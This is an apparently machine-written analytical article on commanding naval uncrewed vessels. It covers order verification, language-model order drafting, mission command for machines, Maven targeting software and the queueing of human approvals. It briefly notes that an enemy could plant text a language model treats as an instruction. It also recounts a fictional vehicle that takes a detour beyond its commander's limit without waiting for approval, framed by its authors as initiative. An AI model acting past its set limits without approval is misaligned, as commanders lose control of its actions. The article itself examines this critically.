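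The picket's order would pass the check, even though the 200-metre rule can prevent the picket from doing its task. "Hold this point" and "stay 200 metres from every vessel" conflict only when a boat heads for the point, and the check does not account for where boats will go. Brutzman also lists two rules that this kind of logic cannot express. The first is that the vehicle must be able to recognise every constraint on its mission. A rule to avoid fishing boats, for example, would not protect an unlit wooden boat that the picket's sensors missed. The second is that the vehicle must be able to achieve every goal.

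A consistent order may still lack the right constraints. The Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, includes queries that list a mission's goals, find the first one and detect loops. The team leaves checking for the necessary ethical constraints to future queries.

One of the team's four test missions shows that a coherent order can still end in a war crime. An enemy makes a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts to the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, the robots first compare the signals with other evidence of identity, and a human must permit lethal force. Nobody gives permission, so the robots look for the real source. The requirement for human permission saves the ship, but it does not come from the formal check, in which the team runs the same queries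 on both versions.

The school therefore promises only that commanders can be confident that "qualified" systems will do what they are told and avoid what they are forbidden to do. To qualify, a system would need extensive simulation, trials at sea and review by officers. As of 2020, the team had designed and diagrammed its missions and begun to simulate them, and it recommended field trials as future work.

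### Plain language, and reading it back

Few captains will want to fill in eight fields when an attack boat is six minutes away. In January 2026 the US military launched a $100 million prize challenge for software that would do it for them. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), published by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, describes software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". The software must also keep the vehicles within constraints that the human operator sets, according to NextGen Defense. At present, each drone needs at least one trained operator to direct it constantly in all but the most basic tasks, Breaking Defense (2026) reports.

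Researchers have already built systems that use language models to convert ordinary instructions into structured plans for underwater vehicles. Strachan's *Team Players* describes two of them, Word2Wave from the University of Florida and OceanChat from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame. Strachan cites no measurements of how often such systems get an order right, and warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. An enemy might also plant text that the model treats as an instruction.

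To turn the captain's sentence into an order, the model would have to identify "that boat" and convert "don't hurt the fishermen" into a distance. It might use 200 metres or 50, or treat the phrase as a preference that protecting the tanker can override, and the finished order would look equally tidy in every case.

The school's researchers think machine learning can help classify contacts but is unsuitable for following rules of engagement. A navy could meet much of that objection by using the language model only to draft the structured order. A separate, conventional program would then reject any draft with a missing field, an undefined term or a value outside the captain's standing limits. The model would have no way to change those limits. Strachan likewise wants any delegation of authority to be explicit and reversible, not inferred by the software.

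The captain then needs a read-back, which the software should compose from the structured order. If a model only rephrased the captain's sentence, the read-back would sound right even when the order was wrong. The read-back should also list any details the model filled in. For the picket, it might be: "Hold between track 14 and tanker, 2.5 miles out, by 02:15. Keep 200 metres from all vessels. Weapons held. Assumed: track 14, 200 metres." This takes about fifteen seconds to say, and the captain has time for that.

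A human subordinate who briefs an order back can also answer questions, such as what they would do if the boat stopped. Software can do something comparable by simulating the order in a few such cases and drawing the picket's path in each. There is little time for this once the boat is closing, so the crew would do better to prepare and simulate a small set of standard orders before sailing. The captain then only has to name one and fill in the track number.

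### Control or command

All of this assumes that the commander should spell out limits in detail. Hepworth and colleagues think machines will increasingly be able to work from the commander's intent, and that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" stands in the way. Nobody has agreed on a definition of that phrase, and UN negotiators now use different wording. Drawing on earlier reviews, the paper finds four common elements:

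- operators with proper training and clear information;
- a means of intervening, with enough time to use it;
- a reliable and predictable system;
- accountability from design to disposal.

The researchers accept that meaningful human control does not require steering by remote control, but they argue that it presumes close supervision, which an enemy will try to disrupt. They also point out that armed forces assign responsibility through command, not according to who could have pressed a stop button.

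*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that a system nobody supervises can still extend the will of the person who deploys it, and so remain under meaningful human control. On that view, the picket's tightly limited order is already a form of control, and the captain needs no new term for it.

Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, "meaningful human command", under which a machine working from the commander's intent may even divide the task and delegate parts of it to other machines. The phrase comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who meant something closer to a pre-authorised rule. Devitt proposed directives that set out in advance what a system may do, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their medical care.

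To show that machines can work this way, Hepworth and colleagues revise Bunker's 2020 assessment of which mission command principles apply to machines.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Applies | Applies |
| Orders that state the result, not the method | Applies in some settings | Applies |
| Intent of the commander | Applies in some settings | Applies |
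| Initiative | Applies in some settings | Applies within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Applies in some settings | Applies, as "functional confidence" |
| Mutual trust | Does not apply | Does not apply |

They base the four upgrades largely on a fictional story. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and the threat from anti-aircraft weapons rules out a helicopter. The commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle instead, which proposes three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track over a faster open route and a slower hidden one, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle is to "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle briefs the order back and leaves.

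Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 or 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

On an hour's journey, the limit would be three minutes and the detour a little over four, so most people would forgive a human driver for taking it. But the story also shows how an order can fail, because "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the vehicle must wait for an answer, or only that it must send a message. It is also unclear whether the 7% includes the earlier delay. If not, the total is 9 or 10%, about twice the limit. Hepworth and colleagues say the vehicle showed disciplined initiative by relaxing the commander's constraints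 to achieve the mission. They wrote the story so that the machine judged correctly, so it illustrates their proposal but is not evidence that a real machine would do as well.

### What intent leaves out

Critics can object that a machine neither understands the purpose of an order nor owes anyone obedience. An officer given a one-sentence intent is also limited by training, knowledge of the law, fear of a court martial and ordinary decency. A machine has only the limits that somebody built in or wrote down, so the same sentence delegates more to it than to the officer. In the strait, a picket allowed to relax its constraints for the sake of the mission might try to save the tanker by firing without approval.

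Work by the school's researchers supports this objection. Brutzman and colleagues hold that AI systems have no capacity for morality, and warn commanders against treating robots as human-like. In a 2022 workshop abstract listed by the Naval Postgraduate School, Peggy Wu and others note that an AI system maximising a reward cannot tell harmless from harmful consequences beyond its specifications.

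Hepworth and colleagues concede that a platoon might think a supply vehicle is loyal because it keeps following one sergeant, when the cause is a quirk in its reward function. They also acknowledge that researchers have "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" what understanding would mean on the machine's side.

In their partial reply, they distinguish mutual trust, which a machine cannot return, from a commander's one-way confidence in a machine that has behaved predictably within known bounds. They suggest that this confidence may be enough for a mission like the evacuation, provided the machine stays reliable and humans keep overseeing it.

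That works in conditions like those where the machine has already proved reliable. But commanders state their intent mainly for situations that nobody foresaw, where a record of good behaviour is least informative. Requiring humans to keep overseeing the machine also brings back some of the supervision that the new term was supposed to replace.

Intent is still useful to a machine if the commander specifies which limits it may exceed. When the picket cannot reach the captain, it could arrive late, burn extra fuel or stray half a mile outside its area, and report afterwards. It could never fire without approval or go within 200 metres of another vessel, even if obeying those limits let the boat through. For each situation in which the picket must ask, the commander would also need to specify what it does if no answer comes, since "notify me" leaves it free to send a message and carry on.

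## Choosing who commands uncrewed vessels

So far, the frigate's captain has been in charge of the picket, but the task group commander could have chosen someone else. A specialist on the group's staff could have kept control of both uncrewed vessels and sent them wherever they were most useful, or a watch team ashore could have steered them and taken the frigate's requests by radio.

A warship falls under two chains of command. The administrative chain trains the crew, maintains the ship and certifies that it is ready. The operational chain decides where the ship goes and what it does. A destroyer's captain answers to both, so most sailors rarely have to think about the difference. With an uncrewed vessel, one unit may own the boat and employ the people who understand it, while another unit gives it orders. A navy can decide who runs one chain without deciding who runs the other, and the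 US Navy has done roughly that.

### Squadrons by type of vehicle

The US Navy has so far assigned each kind of uncrewed vehicle to the crewed force that operates in the same environment. Underwater vehicles belong to the submarine force, surface vessels to the surface force and aerial drones to naval aviation. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, called this his "first inclination", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its ‘unmanned dilemma’* (2026).

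Caudle gave his fullest defence of such squadrons in March at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026). Under what he calls the standard model, an officer with the rank of commander runs the squadron and answers to the headquarters for that type of unit. That headquarters belongs to a fleet, with a budget sponsor and a purchasing process behind it. Caudle complained that people selling him drones show him a picture of one already in the right place at the right moment, but don't explain how it got there, where its home port is or which seals need replacing. In a squadron, someone is responsible for those matters.

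But a squadron with one type of vehicle can rarely do a whole mission. To search the strait for mines, watch it from above and block boats on the surface, the task group would have to borrow from three communities. Caudle accepts this criticism, although it applies to some jobs more than others. Vincent (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* that the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told an Army conference in October that the Navy had used underwater vehicles to clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

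Setting up a squadron of this kind also mainly settles the administrative chain of command. The squadron's commander can provide a working picket and operators who know how to use it, but someone in the strait still has to decide when it moves.

### A robotics commander on the strike group staff

Caudle published his Fighting Instructions, a framework for how the Navy organises, trains, equips and fights, on 9 February 2026, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy's "Fighting Instructions"* (2026). Its "Hedge Strategy" adds uncrewed systems to the main fleet in packages suited to particular problems. A regional commander who needs to hunt submarines can already ask for a standard set of forces. No such set exists for robotic and autonomous systems (RAS), so Caudle wants these systems to be "describable in standard terms, interfaces and outcomes".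 He also tells the Navy to work out how to allocate them.

The next day, Caudle proposed a robotic autonomous systems (RAS) commander. A strike group already has commanders for strike, air and missile defence, sea combat and information warfare, and he could see a RAS commander beside them, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026). This officer would direct packages of air, surface and underwater vehicles to get the results the strike group commander wanted. Caudle added that "we're not there yet", and told DefenseScoop that the idea was only about two weeks old.

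One officer who can see every vehicle could move a scout from a quiet sector to a threatened one. The strike group commander would have a single adviser on what the vehicles can do, and the escort captains would not all have to become experts.

The RAS commander's role could conflict with those of the existing warfare commanders, because each of them is in charge of a kind of fighting, while the RAS commander would be in charge of a kind of equipment. Suppose the picket's missiles can hit both boats and drones. The sea combat commander wants the picket on the tanker's exposed side, the air-defence commander wants it ten miles up the strait, and the RAS commander has other plans for it. The composite warfare structure already has coordinators who share out equipment. Caudle's remarks fit both a commander and a coordinator, since he spoke of this officer commanding packages but also of coordinating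 and advising.

A RAS coordinator would decide which officer gets the picket, and that officer would direct it in the fight. A RAS commander could start an action with it, so another warfare commander would have to keep track of one more person who might open fire in the same water. Starting with a coordinator looks safer, but the coordinator would need to assign the picket before nightfall so that the frigate's captain doesn't lose time requesting it after the fast boat appears.

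### What the US Navy has decided since February

In April, Caudle told reporters he was still "thinking through" a centre to develop tactics for these systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy considers new Warfighting Development Center for robotic and autonomous systems*. Decisions then came quickly, but they were mostly about the administrative chain of command.

In August Cao put development, requirements and purchasing under one manager, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). The tactics centre opened in Virginia on 24 September under Rear Admiral Melvin Smith. Its job is to write doctrine, test systems in realistic conditions and develop the instruction that sailors need before they deploy, according to the Navy's announcement, Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting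 Development Center* (2026). This work fills a gap that Caudle had pointed out at CSIS, where he said that his new packages are not covered by the groups that certify ordinary strike groups.

"A prototype is not combat power," Caudle wrote in a message quoted by Ceder (2026) in *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*. He listed what else is needed, including trained sailors, maintenance, authorities and command relationships.

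A week later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a joint Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command's target date is 1 October 2027, and the department still has to work with Congress on the legislation, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Each service will add its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

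These steps settle who buys the vehicles, writes the tactics and trains the sailors, but none of them creates the officer Caudle described in February. The new joint command could even complicate command at sea if it ends up lending vehicles to strike groups, because another headquarters would have an interest in how captains use them.

### The Roosevelt deployment

On 14 October Cao announced that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had become the first to deploy with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel. He called the vessel a force multiplier and added, "Imagine having more guns out there."

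The Navy has not said which vessel it is or what it carries, but the manufacturer Leidos said on 8 September that its Seahawk was operating with the group, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). The deployment date is also uncertain. Cao said the group deployed on 8 October, but Vincent and Naval Today both report that the carrier left California in late September.

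Seahawk is a 145-ton, three-hulled vessel. Its supplier, Leidos, says it can follow the collision rules, avoid forbidden zones, and switch to another communications path if the main one fails, but has published no results from this deployment to support those claims. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) notes that Seahawk was delivered unarmed in 2021, mainly for surveillance and tracking submarines. It may still be unarmed.

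The vessel is too big for another ship to carry, so it has to keep up with the group and refuel at sea. The destroyer USS Chafee practised refuelling it from astern before the deployment. Neither Cao nor Leidos has said which officer gives the vessel its orders or what grade of control that officer holds. Those facts would be the most useful for the question of command. Without them, the deployment shows that the Navy is willing to send such a vessel across an ocean with a carrier, but it isn't yet evidence for any of the possible command arrangements.

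### The Royal Navy's specialist squadron

The Royal Navy commissioned a separate unit for uncrewed boats, the 1st Autonomous Squadron, at Portsmouth on 5 November 2026. The squadron is part of a "hybrid navy" plan that has £1.5 billion over four years. Hill (2026) reports in *Hybrid is here* that the government released details of the plan's force structure in June. Caudle dislikes the American version of the term, "hybrid fleet", because it makes him picture a pie chart with crewed and uncrewed slices. He prefers to think of a crewed navy that adds machines for particular problems.

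The Royal Navy's first autonomous squadron has about 180 people, as many as a Type 23 frigate, and works in two watches to operate round the clock. It will start with Rattler training boats and Kraken K3 Scouts, according to Allison (2026), in *Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron*. Commander Helen Coxon is in charge. Bahtic (2026), in *Royal Navy establishes first autonomous squadron as hybrid fleet takes shape*, quotes her as saying that the squadron will operate its vessels on their own or in a task group with allies, and bring new ones into the fleet.

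When the squadron works alone, Coxon can hold both chains of command. The people who train with the boats also fight with them, and if a boat behaves oddly, the commanding officer has probably seen it do so before. Fabey (2026), in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, reports a US view that the US Navy should rely more on concepts that use only uncrewed systems, instead of pairing them with crewed ships. That approach would favour units like this squadron.

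When the squadron joins a task group, someone has to write down what authority the group commander temporarily has over its boats. With only tactical control, the group has to go back to the squadron to change a boat's task. If the group commander has operational control, Coxon's watch may steer boats on a mission it didn't help plan. The squadron operates only boats, but the Royal Navy also launched one-way strike drones from HMS Queen Elizabeth in October. A task group with both would still need someone to coordinate them, so the British may face Caudle's problem from the other direction.

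### Control from a crewed ship or from ashore

Whoever commands the vessels, navies must also decide where to put the operators. One option is a mothership. Caudle has talked about using these large crewed ships to supply other ships with uncrewed systems. A mothership can refuel and repair its vessels and control them over short radio links, and its captain knows the local situation at first hand. The case for a mothership is stronger over long distances. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published in November 2026, reports Caudle's warning that what works in Ukraine is much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. At 12 knots that passage takes more than seventeen days, and a small vessel is likely to need help on the way.

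The drawback is that the captain also has to command their own ship in combat. In the strait, the frigate's crew had to watch the tanker, the fishing boats and their own air defences while working out what the picket was doing. A mothership is also an obvious target, and the force needs a plan for losing it.

Operators ashore can work regular watches, take up no bunks and sit beside the engineers who know the software. They are also less exposed to attack than operators at sea. At the squadron's commissioning, sailors manoeuvred the Kraken and Rattler boats around Portsmouth Harbour from a control hub, which shows that the equipment works over a short distance in friendly water. But in a distant strait, an enemy could jam the link to a boat, and operators in Portsmouth would not have heard the captain's briefing that afternoon.

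The table applies each arrangement to the moment when the picket had to block the fast boat.

| Arrangement | Who orders the picket to block | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Squadron by type of vehicle | The officer who has borrowed it, here the frigate's captain | The captain knows little about how the vessel behaves |
| RAS commander on the staff | The RAS commander, or the captain if the vessel is already assigned | Another warfare commander is using it |
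| Specialist squadron | The squadron's watch, at the task group's request | The watch doesn't know the group commander's intent |
| Crewed command ship | The command ship's captain | The crew is busy defending its own ship |
| Control from ashore | The officer of the shore watch | The request and the order both depend on long-distance links |

A navy can combine these arrangements. The British already pair a specialist squadron with a shore hub, and an American group could take an uncrewed vessel from a surface squadron, let a coordinator assign it and have a destroyer control it. For a frigate with two uncrewed vessels, the simplest combination is probably to give the frigate's captain tactical control for the whole passage and put a few of the squadron's specialists aboard. A coordinator becomes worthwhile when several ships need the same uncrewed vessels at the same time.

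### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Researchers who study people working with robots use an estimate called fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can handle. It needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right. Then:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

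With a neglect time of 12 minutes and an interaction time of 3 minutes, the formula gives 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 vehicles. The operator handles the first vehicle from minute 0 to minute 3, and it can then run unattended until minute 15. Those 12 minutes are enough to handle four more vehicles for 3 minutes each. At minute 15 the operator returns to the first vehicle, just as it needs attention again. The "plus one" is the vehicle the operator is handling while the others run unattended.

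This operator can handle at most five vehicles, because five 3-minute turns fill the whole fifteen-minute cycle. If one vehicle takes 6 minutes instead of 3, every vehicle after it waits 3 minutes past its limit, and the operator can't catch up. With four vehicles, each cycle would have 3 spare minutes, enough to absorb that delay.

Operators also need time to remember what each vehicle was doing. If that takes a minute at every switch, the interaction time rises to 4 minutes and the estimate falls to 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. Busy water also lowers the estimate. A vessel that can run alone for 12 minutes in the open ocean might manage only 3 minutes among fishing boats, which gives 3 ÷ 3 + 1 = 2 even without the extra minute for switching.

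An operator can handle fewer vehicles in an emergency than the formula suggests, because it applies only when vehicles need help at different times. A jammer or a fishing fleet can affect all of them at once. If five vehicles call together and each takes 3 minutes, the last waits 12 minutes before the operator looks at it. In the 6 minutes that the captain had in the strait, one operator can deal with two vehicles, so a navy that assigned five to each operator on the basis of quiet passages would have too few operators in an emergency.

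Five is also within the Australian Defence Force's range of three to seven subordinate organisations for one commander, but this is weak support for the number because the range is for units with their own leaders, who can solve most problems without help. Adding operators doesn't solve everything either. Four operators could supervise twenty vessels on a calm day, but if the vessels are armed and one officer approves every shot, requests will queue for that officer instead.

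Steering seems to be a small part of the work of running uncrewed boats, judging by the squadron in Portsmouth. If its two watches are equal, each has about 90 people. Even twenty boats would need only ten operators on watch if each operator controlled two. Others have to launch, repair, arm and plan for the boats, so taking the crew off a vessel moves many of the jobs elsewhere. RUSI's *The Human Capital Challenge for the Hybrid Navy Concept*, an October 2026 article by a British naval officer, Lieutenant Commander Rhodri Humphreys, argues more generally that people, not technology, give a navy its advantage.

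### Junior specialists and command experience

The people who know these machines best are often junior. The US Navy created an enlisted trade called robotics warfare in February 2024, and *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating* (Correll, 2024) reports that its first intake was to be "small and selective". In September 2026 Hegseth announced new job categories in every service so that "autonomous warfighters" could make a career of this work.

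There is a good argument for giving these specialists more authority. An operator with several vessels and a few minutes for each has no time to explain every problem to a senior officer, who may not understand it anyway. In the strait, a petty officer who had spent a year with the classification software might have warned the captain that it worked badly in the dark.

But a specialist who knows how a picket behaves may not know when to use force. They may never have taken a ship through a fishing fleet at night, or had to guess whether a nervous skipper would stop. In the first Patriot shootdown, the decision fell to a lieutenant just out of training. That is a warning about inexperience, although inexperience may not have been the only cause.

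Navies could divide authority according to these two kinds of knowledge. Specialists could be allowed to stop a vessel, recall it, or declare it unfit for a task without asking anyone. Mistakes in these decisions usually cause delays or leave a gap in the defence, and the captain could overrule the specialists. Authority to fire would stay with the captain or a qualified warfare officer. A specialist who wanted that authority would have to earn it by standing watches at sea, and the captain would grant it by name and in writing, as captains already do for the officers who may activate automatic firing on Aegis ships.

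Navies still need a way to develop future RAS commanders. Few specialists will learn to run a task group if they spend their whole careers in their own trade, and ordinary warfare officers who pass through for two years will leave at about the time they become useful. Squadrons are a partial answer because they let officers hold a command without a ship. Coxon is responsible for as many people as the captain of a frigate, and a promotion board could treat the two jobs as equal. Otherwise, ambitious officers will continue to prefer commanding a frigate.

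## Matching the pace of machine recommendations to human judgement

Some decisions still go to one officer however a navy divides up its uncrewed vessels, and software can prepare advice for these decisions faster than anyone can judge it. Scott wrote in *Trust in the machine* that navies turned to AI partly because sensors and data links threatened to overwhelm warfare teams with information. The software shortens the work of collecting and sorting that information, but the time saved can be lost before a person reads its recommendations.

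### How Maven gets from a sensor to a strike

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that the US military uses mainly for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition programs search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select the target and see which aircraft or launchers could hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

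Before Maven, people moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon later added language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) concludes that Claude mostly helps people operate Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets.

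Several groups of people still handle a target before anyone strikes it. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, intelligence staff at Central Command build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of schools, hospitals and similar places. A "weaponeer" chooses munitions, lawyers advise, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then issue orders, typically planning two days ahead, and a human approves each target.

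*Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) describes Maven as a sequence in which people and machines each work from the other's output. Speeding up one step in such a sequence sends more work to the next. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that artillery units with faster targeting will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Earlier in the sequence, faster recommendations can similarly overload the officer who approves them.

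### What 20 people did in place of 2,000

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely considered the most efficient in American history.

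The comparison measures how many people it takes to produce a given output. In the exercises, soldiers found possible targets, filtered them down to lawful ones, ranked them, assigned them to firing units and shot at practice targets. Probasco withheld details of the system because the Army was still using it, and gave no figures for how long anyone spent on a target or how often they were wrong. The result is good evidence that software can replace a great deal of fetching and forwarding information, but not that 20 people can judge as many targets as carefully as 2,000.

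*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's hundredfold figure as a cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the figure refers to a difference in staff. The Economist reports a smaller saving from a classified study, in which Palantir's system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower.

Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have to make one every 72 seconds and do nothing else.

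### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The US military used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*), an average of about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven.

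The figure of 86 seconds per target doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each one. Caine also said that the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets. Staff can also work in parallel. Twenty officers dividing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have almost 29 minutes for each. The count also leaves out every target that somebody examined and rejected.

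The first day is also a poor guide to the usual pace, because a force begins with a list of targets it has already prepared. Israel said it hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in the first 24 hours of its September 2024 campaign, and the number then dropped to 280, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from air strikes. DefenseScoop reported that the United States had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, which averages roughly 460 a day.

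None of this shows that the reviews were careful. A target can stay on a list for years without anyone checking it again, which may be what happened with the school that an American missile hit in Minab. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight in Iran "remains unclear". The 20 seconds per target that Lacey cited for Israel's Lavender system should also be treated with caution. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept.

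Another figure of 1,000 a day measures how many targets the software can process. The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. At the higher rate, it would produce a target every 17 seconds. No published figure shows how many of those a person could properly examine.

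Faster targeting is not necessarily better targeting. The Economist says that modern systems are far better at locating targets and at limiting civilian deaths per strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, which rose after the system was introduced. Those early experiments may not be a good guide to today's version, and Maven may not have caused the rise. But even if each strike kills fewer civilians, a force that strikes ten times as often can kill more in total.

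### Options nobody asked for

Use of Maven is still spreading. The US Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon is also adding software that needs less prompting. In June the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Officials stress that the agents don't select or strike targets by themselves. They also promise rigorous testing, but the announcement gives no test results.

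In the process The Economist describes, a commander asks for options and the staff supplies them. Agents that scan continuously can instead offer options whenever they find something, so the number depends on the software and the enemy's activity. The commander may also find it hard to learn which agent produced an option and how well that agent has been performing. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

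### A queue at one officer's desk

Suppose one officer on the frigate reviews all the recommendations from the scout, the picket and the ship's own sensors. A recommendation might be to hail a boat, move the picket or send the scout for a closer look. Each review takes 90 seconds on average, so the officer can do 40 an hour. After five minutes a recommendation is no longer useful, because the boat it concerns has come too close or gone elsewhere.

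The simplest model of such a queue makes three assumptions. Recommendations arrive at random, although at a steady average rate. Review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution, in mathematical terms). And the officer takes recommendations in the order they arrive, finishing each before starting the next. Then:

average time to a decision = 1 ÷ (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

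With 40 reviews and 30 arrivals an hour, the average time from arrival to decision, including both the wait and the review, is 1 ÷ (40 − 30) hours, or 6 minutes. With 38 arrivals, it is 1 ÷ (40 − 38) hours, or 30 minutes. The share of decisions that take longer than *t* hours is *e* to the power of −(reviews per hour − arrivals per hour) × *t*. For 30 arrivals and a limit of five minutes (a twelfth of an hour), that is *e* to the power of −0.83, or about 43%.

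| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Decisions that come after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2.9 minutes | 17% |
| 30 | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 38 | 30 minutes | 85% |

Raising arrivals by about a quarter, from 30 to 38 an hour, makes the average time five times as long, even though the officer can still review recommendations faster than they arrive. This happens because the officer can't use quiet minutes to review recommendations that haven't arrived yet. If nothing arrives for five minutes and then four come together, three have to wait. At 38 an hour, the officer has only about three spare minutes in each hour to clear the backlog.

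These figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the average delay at 38 recommendations an hour would be about 16 minutes instead of 30. If recommendations also arrived at perfectly regular intervals, none would wait. The figures are long-run averages, so an officer who starts the watch with an empty screen will have shorter delays for the first few hours. But fishing boats and attacks tend to come in bunches, which makes queues longer, and officers get tired.

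In the model, faster software can make decisions slower. Suppose a human staff took ten minutes to prepare each recommendation and produced 30 an hour. The officer's decision would come an average of 16 minutes after the first radar contact. If new software prepared each recommendation in five seconds but produced 38 an hour, the average would rise to 30 minutes. The officer would be better off if the software were just as fast but produced no more than 30 an hour.

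### How approval becomes a formality

An officer who sees the queue growing will probably speed up. Cutting the average review from 90 seconds to 60 raises the officer's capacity to 60 reviews an hour. Even with 38 arrivals an hour, the average time to a decision then falls to under three minutes, and only 16% of decisions come too late. The watch looks excellent if the screen measures only delay, but the officer may have saved those 30 seconds by not checking a second camera.

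Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic of Maven, came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had picked them. This is one man's experience, and most of the targets he accepted may have been good ones. The habit forms partly because the recommendations are usually good. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. After 200 correct recommendations, an operator pays less attention to the next one, even if it needs checking.

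A record of approvals is weak evidence that anyone judged the targets. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional commission in September that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mysyshyn doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it, and added that the person often lacks the information to challenge it. More time would not make up for that missing information unless the person could also get evidence from outside the machine.

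### Showing the officer less

The software can rank recommendations so that the officer sees the most urgent first. Suppose it marks 8 of the 38 recommendations each hour as urgent, and the officer always takes those next. Urgent ones then get a decision in a little over 3 minutes on average, while the other 30 take about 37 minutes. The officer does the same amount of work as before, but important decisions come much sooner if the software identifies them correctly. If it classes the attack boat as a fishing boat, the most important decision of the night waits longer than it would in an unranked queue. Ranking by the time left before each recommendation expires is safer than ranking by threat alone, because speed and distance are easier to measure than intent. The officer could also check a few low-ranked recommendations every hour.

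Grouping combines similar recommendations into one decision. Five boats leaving the same harbour might take four minutes to review together, compared with seven and a half separately. If everything came in such groups, the officer's workload would fall by nearly half. However, a four-minute review uses most of the five-minute limit, and the decision on all five boats has to wait until it ends. Grouping also encourages the officer to give every boat the same answer. If four boats are fishing and a fifth is using them as cover, an officer who chooses "ignore this group" will miss the fifth. The software should therefore show how each member differs from the rest, and let the officer take one out without reopening the whole group.

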